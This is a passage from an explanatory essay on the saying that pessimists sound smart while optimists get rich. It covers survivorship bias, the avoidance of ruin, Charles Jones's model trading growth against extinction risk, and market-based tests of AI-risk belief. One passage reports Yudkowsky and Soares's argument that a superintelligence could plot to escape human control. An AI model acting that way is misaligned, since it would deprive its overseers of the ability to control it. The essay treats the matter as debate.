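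Suppose 900 very optimistic people and 100 cautious ones start companies, and 1% of the optimists and 2% of the cautious founders become rich. Nine optimists and two cautious founders will be rich. A journalist who interviews all eleven will meet mostly optimists and may conclude that optimism is the secret of success, though in this example the optimists were half as likely to become rich. To learn whether optimism helps, the journalist would also have to interview the founders who failed. Zuckerberg was as hopeful about the metaverse, a virtual world in which people would work and play, as he had been about Facebook, but Mollman reports that Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on it with little to show.

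Pessimists have also made fortunes. In *The Greatest Trade Ever* (2009), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman describes how the hedge fund manager John Paulson bought insurance against defaults on risky American mortgages before house prices fell. Paulson's firm made about $15 billion from the bet in 2007, and nearly $4 billion of that went to Paulson. His bet had the same structure as the start-up investor's, with small regular payments and a very large possible gain. His success is no better evidence for pessimism than Facebook's is for optimism, because few people write books about investors who insured themselves against crashes that never came, or that came after their money ran out.

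### Ruin

In *Partner With Rational Optimists*, the technology investor Naval Ravikant, known as Naval, gives one of the clearest arguments for betting on success (Naval, 2019). He imagines two people in a jungle who hear a tiger. The pessimist runs and survives, and the optimist gets eaten. Naval thinks people inherited their pessimism from the survivors, and that it no longer suits a world where possible gains are unlimited and losses are usually limited. He argues that a founder who fails has only lost "a few million dollars of investor money", and that the investors have plenty more.

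This argument holds only if the possible loss is limited, as Naval acknowledges. He tells people to avoid "total ruin", by which he means prison, serious physical harm or the loss of all their savings, and never to gamble everything at once. More generally, ruin is a loss too large for later bets to recover. By his reasoning, pessimism was the right policy in the jungle because a single mistake could be fatal, and it would still be right wherever that is true.

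Repeatedly risking everything is likely to end in ruin, even when the odds are excellent. Suppose a gamble doubles everything a player owns with 95% probability and otherwise takes everything. Each round multiplies her wealth by 1.9 on average, so after 20 rounds her expected wealth is 1.9 to the power of 20, or about 376,000, times her original stake. But she has anything left only if she has won every round, and the chance of that falls below half by the fourteenth round and to about 36% by the twentieth. The average is so high because a player who wins all 20 rounds has just over a million times her stake, while everyone else has nothing.

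Someone who predicted a win before every round of this gamble would be right 95% of the time, and the pessimist who predicted that every start-up would fail was right 90% of the time. In both cases, following the more accurate forecaster would have been a mistake. If 1,000 people played the gamble, about 360 would finish enormously rich, and they would all remember that they had made money by continuing to play.

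A player who judged gambles only by expected value would keep staking everything, because each new round raises the average. If she staked half of her wealth each time, her expected value after 20 rounds would be much lower, at about 1,700 times her starting wealth. But one loss would only halve her wealth, and she would have about a 74% chance of finishing with at least 1,100 times what she started with. Investors can protect themselves in a similar way by spreading their money across countries. Someone who had all his money in Russian shares in 1917 had nothing left to benefit from high returns in other countries over the next century, whereas someone who had a tenth of his money there lost only that tenth.

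## How the saying is used against AI-risk concern, and the replies

AI-risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that people should take precautions. Some opponents reply with the investors' saying. In his newsletter The Curiosity Chronicle, Sahil Bloom writes that AI may make this the best time in history for curious people. "Pessimists sound smart. Optimists get rich," he writes, adding that he does not only mean money.

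More often, people make the argument without those words. The best-known example is *Why AI Will Save the World*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. He asks what evidence could falsify the fear of AI, complains that worried people mostly reply "You can't prove it won't happen!", and then questions their motives. He suggests that some exaggerate the danger to make their own work look important, and that others earn a living from it. He also argues, without reference to motives, that people own and control AI as they do any other technology.

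His next essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), has the sentence "We are told to be pessimistic" under the heading "Lies". It endorses "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". This is more or less the programme of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. In his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis said he had yet to find a word of the manifesto he disagreed with.

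Others have made similar arguments since. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's AI had raced ahead of the rest by improving itself. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the podcast No Priors in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with talk of the end of the world. Joan Westenberg comes closest to the saying in *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, where she writes that pessimists have "the best narratives and the worst track record". But she is answering a scenario from the research firm Citrini in which AI destroys office workers' incomes, not a prediction of extinction.

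### Crawford on AI safety

Crawford, who helped popularize the saying, does not use it to dismiss AI-risk concern. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023), he rejects both the pessimists who want to stop progress and the optimists who dismiss the risks. He asks people who love technology to look for the dangers and fix them. Even if AI never develops goals of its own, he says, simple bugs could cause disasters once it controls planes and power plants. He also fears regulation so strict that nothing gets approved, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

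In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford lists "rogue AI" among the risks that come with progress, next to pollution and radiation. His model for dealing with such risks is how electricity, which at first caused more fires than it prevented, was made safer. Fire insurers sponsored a laboratory to test electrical products, and one ten-cent toaster it tested caught fire within six minutes. Manufacturers came to want the laboratory's label because customers would pay more for products that carried it.

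In *No silver bullet* (January 2026), Crawford expects AI safety to come from many partial measures, as fire safety came from hydrants, alarms and building codes. He criticises people who reject any measure that would not stop the most powerful AI imaginable, but grants that they have a good reason, since some disasters may be too large to learn from. This seems to be the main weakness of his comparison with fire, because people survived the Chicago fire of 1871 and wrote better building codes afterwards.

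### Motives and arguments

When Andreessen questions the motives of worried people, he risks the genetic fallacy, just as Mill did. Someone paid to worry about AI could still be right. An opponent could point out that Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, but that would not refute him either. His demand for a testable hypothesis is much better, because it is about the claim itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they are more hopeful than the average person about nuclear power and genetic engineering, and less worried than most about nuclear war. They make an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. They argue that researchers are trying to build it and will probably succeed, that current methods give people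 very little control over what it would aim for, and that most of the possible aims would be bad for humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people can settle the matter by weighing hopeful stories against frightening ones. If someone predicted that in two hundred years there would be exactly eight whales, all purple, anyone could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens, but it would still be very unlikely because it is so specific. They think a good outcome from superintelligence is specific in the same way. The comparison depends on their claim about control, though, because they allow that a very specific outcome can happen if powerful forces steer towards it, and AI companies are trying to steer towards a good one. Whether the companies can do so is a technical question, and a person's temperament is not evidence about the answer.

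Defenders of the saying can reasonably answer that they are only correcting a known bias. But the experiments with book reviews and hard disks measured how people judge speakers, and no one has measured how much of the concern about AI comes from this effect. There may also be a bias in favour of technology. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that technology will soon do whatever people can imagine it doing. This could lead an investor to expect a cure for cancer too soon, or Yudkowsky and Soares to expect superintelligence too soon.

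### Betting everyone's life

Naval made an exception for ruin when he argued for betting on success, and extinction is ruin. It would also kill people who never agreed to the bet, whereas a failed start-up mostly costs its investors money they chose to risk.

Even so, it does not follow that no risk of extinction is worth taking. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises their consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. They should continue as long as

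δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so people should go on. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12%, and they should never start.

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and v rises. With δ at 1%, they should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume instead that well-being has a ceiling.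 Jones measures risk aversion with a number γ, which is 1 for log utility. Any value above 1 implies a ceiling. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. Jones says that his figures for δ are "completely made up", so these results show how the answer depends on the assumptions, not how dangerous AI is.

In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they switch the AI on. The table gives the largest risk of extinction they should accept.

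| Benefit if the AI succeeds | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify far more risk because, as Jones puts it, a longer life and a risk of death are "in the same units".

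This gives optimists their best reply, which is that delay also leads to deaths. Andreessen says any slowing of AI will do so, and calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Suppose, as Jones does in the last row, that AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. In a world of eight billion people, each year of delay would then mean about 40 million more deaths. But a 0.5% chance of extinction also means 40 million deaths on average. So if we count only deaths among people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Counting the growth lost during the delay would raise that threshold, and counting future generations would lower it, probably by a lot.

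Jones's model cannot settle this, because the people in it choose between having the AI now and never having it, which makes the loss from refusing look very large. When he puts much more weight on the distant future and assumes infinite consumption and half the death rate, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises to 91%, since refusing would deny longer lives to every later generation. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while researchers make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause, and in the results from its corrected code, released in August 2025, some pause is best under certain assumptions. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

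### A record with no survivors

Westenberg's point about track records is fair when applied to economic forecasts, because people survive recessions and can count how many of the predicted ones happened. But nobody would survive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so every such prediction that people can look back on must have failed, however large the danger was.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a related mistake in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). A security guard hears noises at night that always turn out to be the wind, so he stops getting up to look. He is right nearly every time, but his employer could replace him with a rock painted with the message that there are no robbers, which would be wrong only on the night of a robbery. This is Mill's point about the sage in reverse, since someone who always predicts that things will be fine can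 also build up an excellent record without any judgment.

Suppose one noise in a thousand is a burglar who would steal $50,000 worth of goods. Ignoring a noise then costs $50 on average, so the guard should look if looking takes a dollar's worth of effort. It doesn't follow that people should act on every alarm. A guard who evacuated the building at each noise would be worse than the rock, and slowing AI could do great harm if Andreessen is right about the lives AI would save.

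Humanity's survival so far may still be some evidence that the risk of extinction is low. If the risk had been 1% a year for the past 80 years, humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving them, compared with 92% if the risk had been 0.1%. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. If they can, it favours the lower figure by only about two to one. It is even weaker evidence about the risk from superintelligence, because humanity has not yet lived with one.

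Near-misses and smaller disasters are better evidence because they leave witnesses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Such incidents show roughly how often warning systems fail, but not how often the last person in the chain would fail too. For AI, accidents with today's systems can show whether developers notice faults and correct them. If such accidents became rarer as AI grew more capable, people worried about AI ought to worry less. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could plot to escape, which a faulty warning system cannot do, so a good record with weaker systems might not predict how a superintelligence would behave.

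People can also check worried forecasters' predictions about what will happen before any catastrophe. Sacks did this when he said that no company had raced ahead. It was a legitimate test, although a takeoff that had not happened by August 2025 could still happen later.

### Why not bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen, the economist who helped name progress studies, asks people who expect an AI catastrophe why they have not bet against the stock market. If they are right and investors have not noticed, share prices are too high. Refusing to bet might mean they do not believe what they say.

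The usual reply is that nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Many people worried about AI also expect it to make companies enormously profitable first. Someone who expects five years of soaring share prices followed by extinction would lose money by betting against shares during those years.

A bet can avoid the problem of collecting if the person who expects disaster is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, so it appeals only to someone who would want to borrow at that rate, given his estimate of the danger.

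Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish extended this idea to the whole economy in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect, and γ and δ mean much the same as in Jones's model. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. Expecting 20% growth would raise it to 21%, because people who will soon be rich have little reason to save. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%, because people who may soon be dead have little reason to save either. Long-term rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, and they concluded that markets expected neither a boom nor a catastrophe from AI in the next 30 years.

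Their argument also suggests a better version of Cowen's question, because a bet on rising interest rates could pay off before the catastrophe. If the rate after inflation rose from 2% to 5%, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would fall by about 58%, and anyone who had bet against the bond could collect at once. But for the bet to be useful, other traders would have to become worried while there was still time to spend the winnings.

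Critics doubt that interest rates reveal this much. Bond traders may know little about AI, and a few well-informed people cannot move a market worth trillions of dollars. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this would mean that traders came to expect less growth or less danger, but rates would also fall if the releases made people want to save more. Low rates are some evidence against an imminent upheaval, and they count equally against optimists who expect AI to make everyone rich very soon.

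### Who the optimists are

The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" fit this debate badly. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a 2025 scenario of AI catastrophe, expects extremely fast progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Yet in July the group had proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) calls the "doomsters" an outgrowth of techno-optimism, because doomsters and techno-optimists both believe huge changes are coming soon.

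Many members of the public doubt that AI works well, which is a different kind of pessimism from fearing it. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, describes AI enthusiasts' frustration with people who think that AI has stalled or produces only "slop". Someone who thinks AI barely works has little reason to fear that it will kill everyone. Crawford said in 2023 that fear of AI had taken so long to spread because most people were too pessimistic to believe that it would work.

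People who worry about AI risk are not generally hostile to technology, either. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* that the AI safety advocates she knows are nerdy early adopters who admire the industrial revolution. Many of them are optimists in the first sense, because they believe a far better world is possible, and pessimists in the second, because they forecast disaster if AI companies carry on as they are.

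Some are also optimists in the third sense and have bet their careers on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from several leading AI companies.

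People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, and in October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. That month, Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* reported that each of its seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Wealth does not separate people who worry about AI risk from people who don't, and an investor who refused to back anyone who talked about extinction would have missed Anthropic. The founders' success does not show that they are right about the danger, because a company can be very valuable until the day of a catastrophe.
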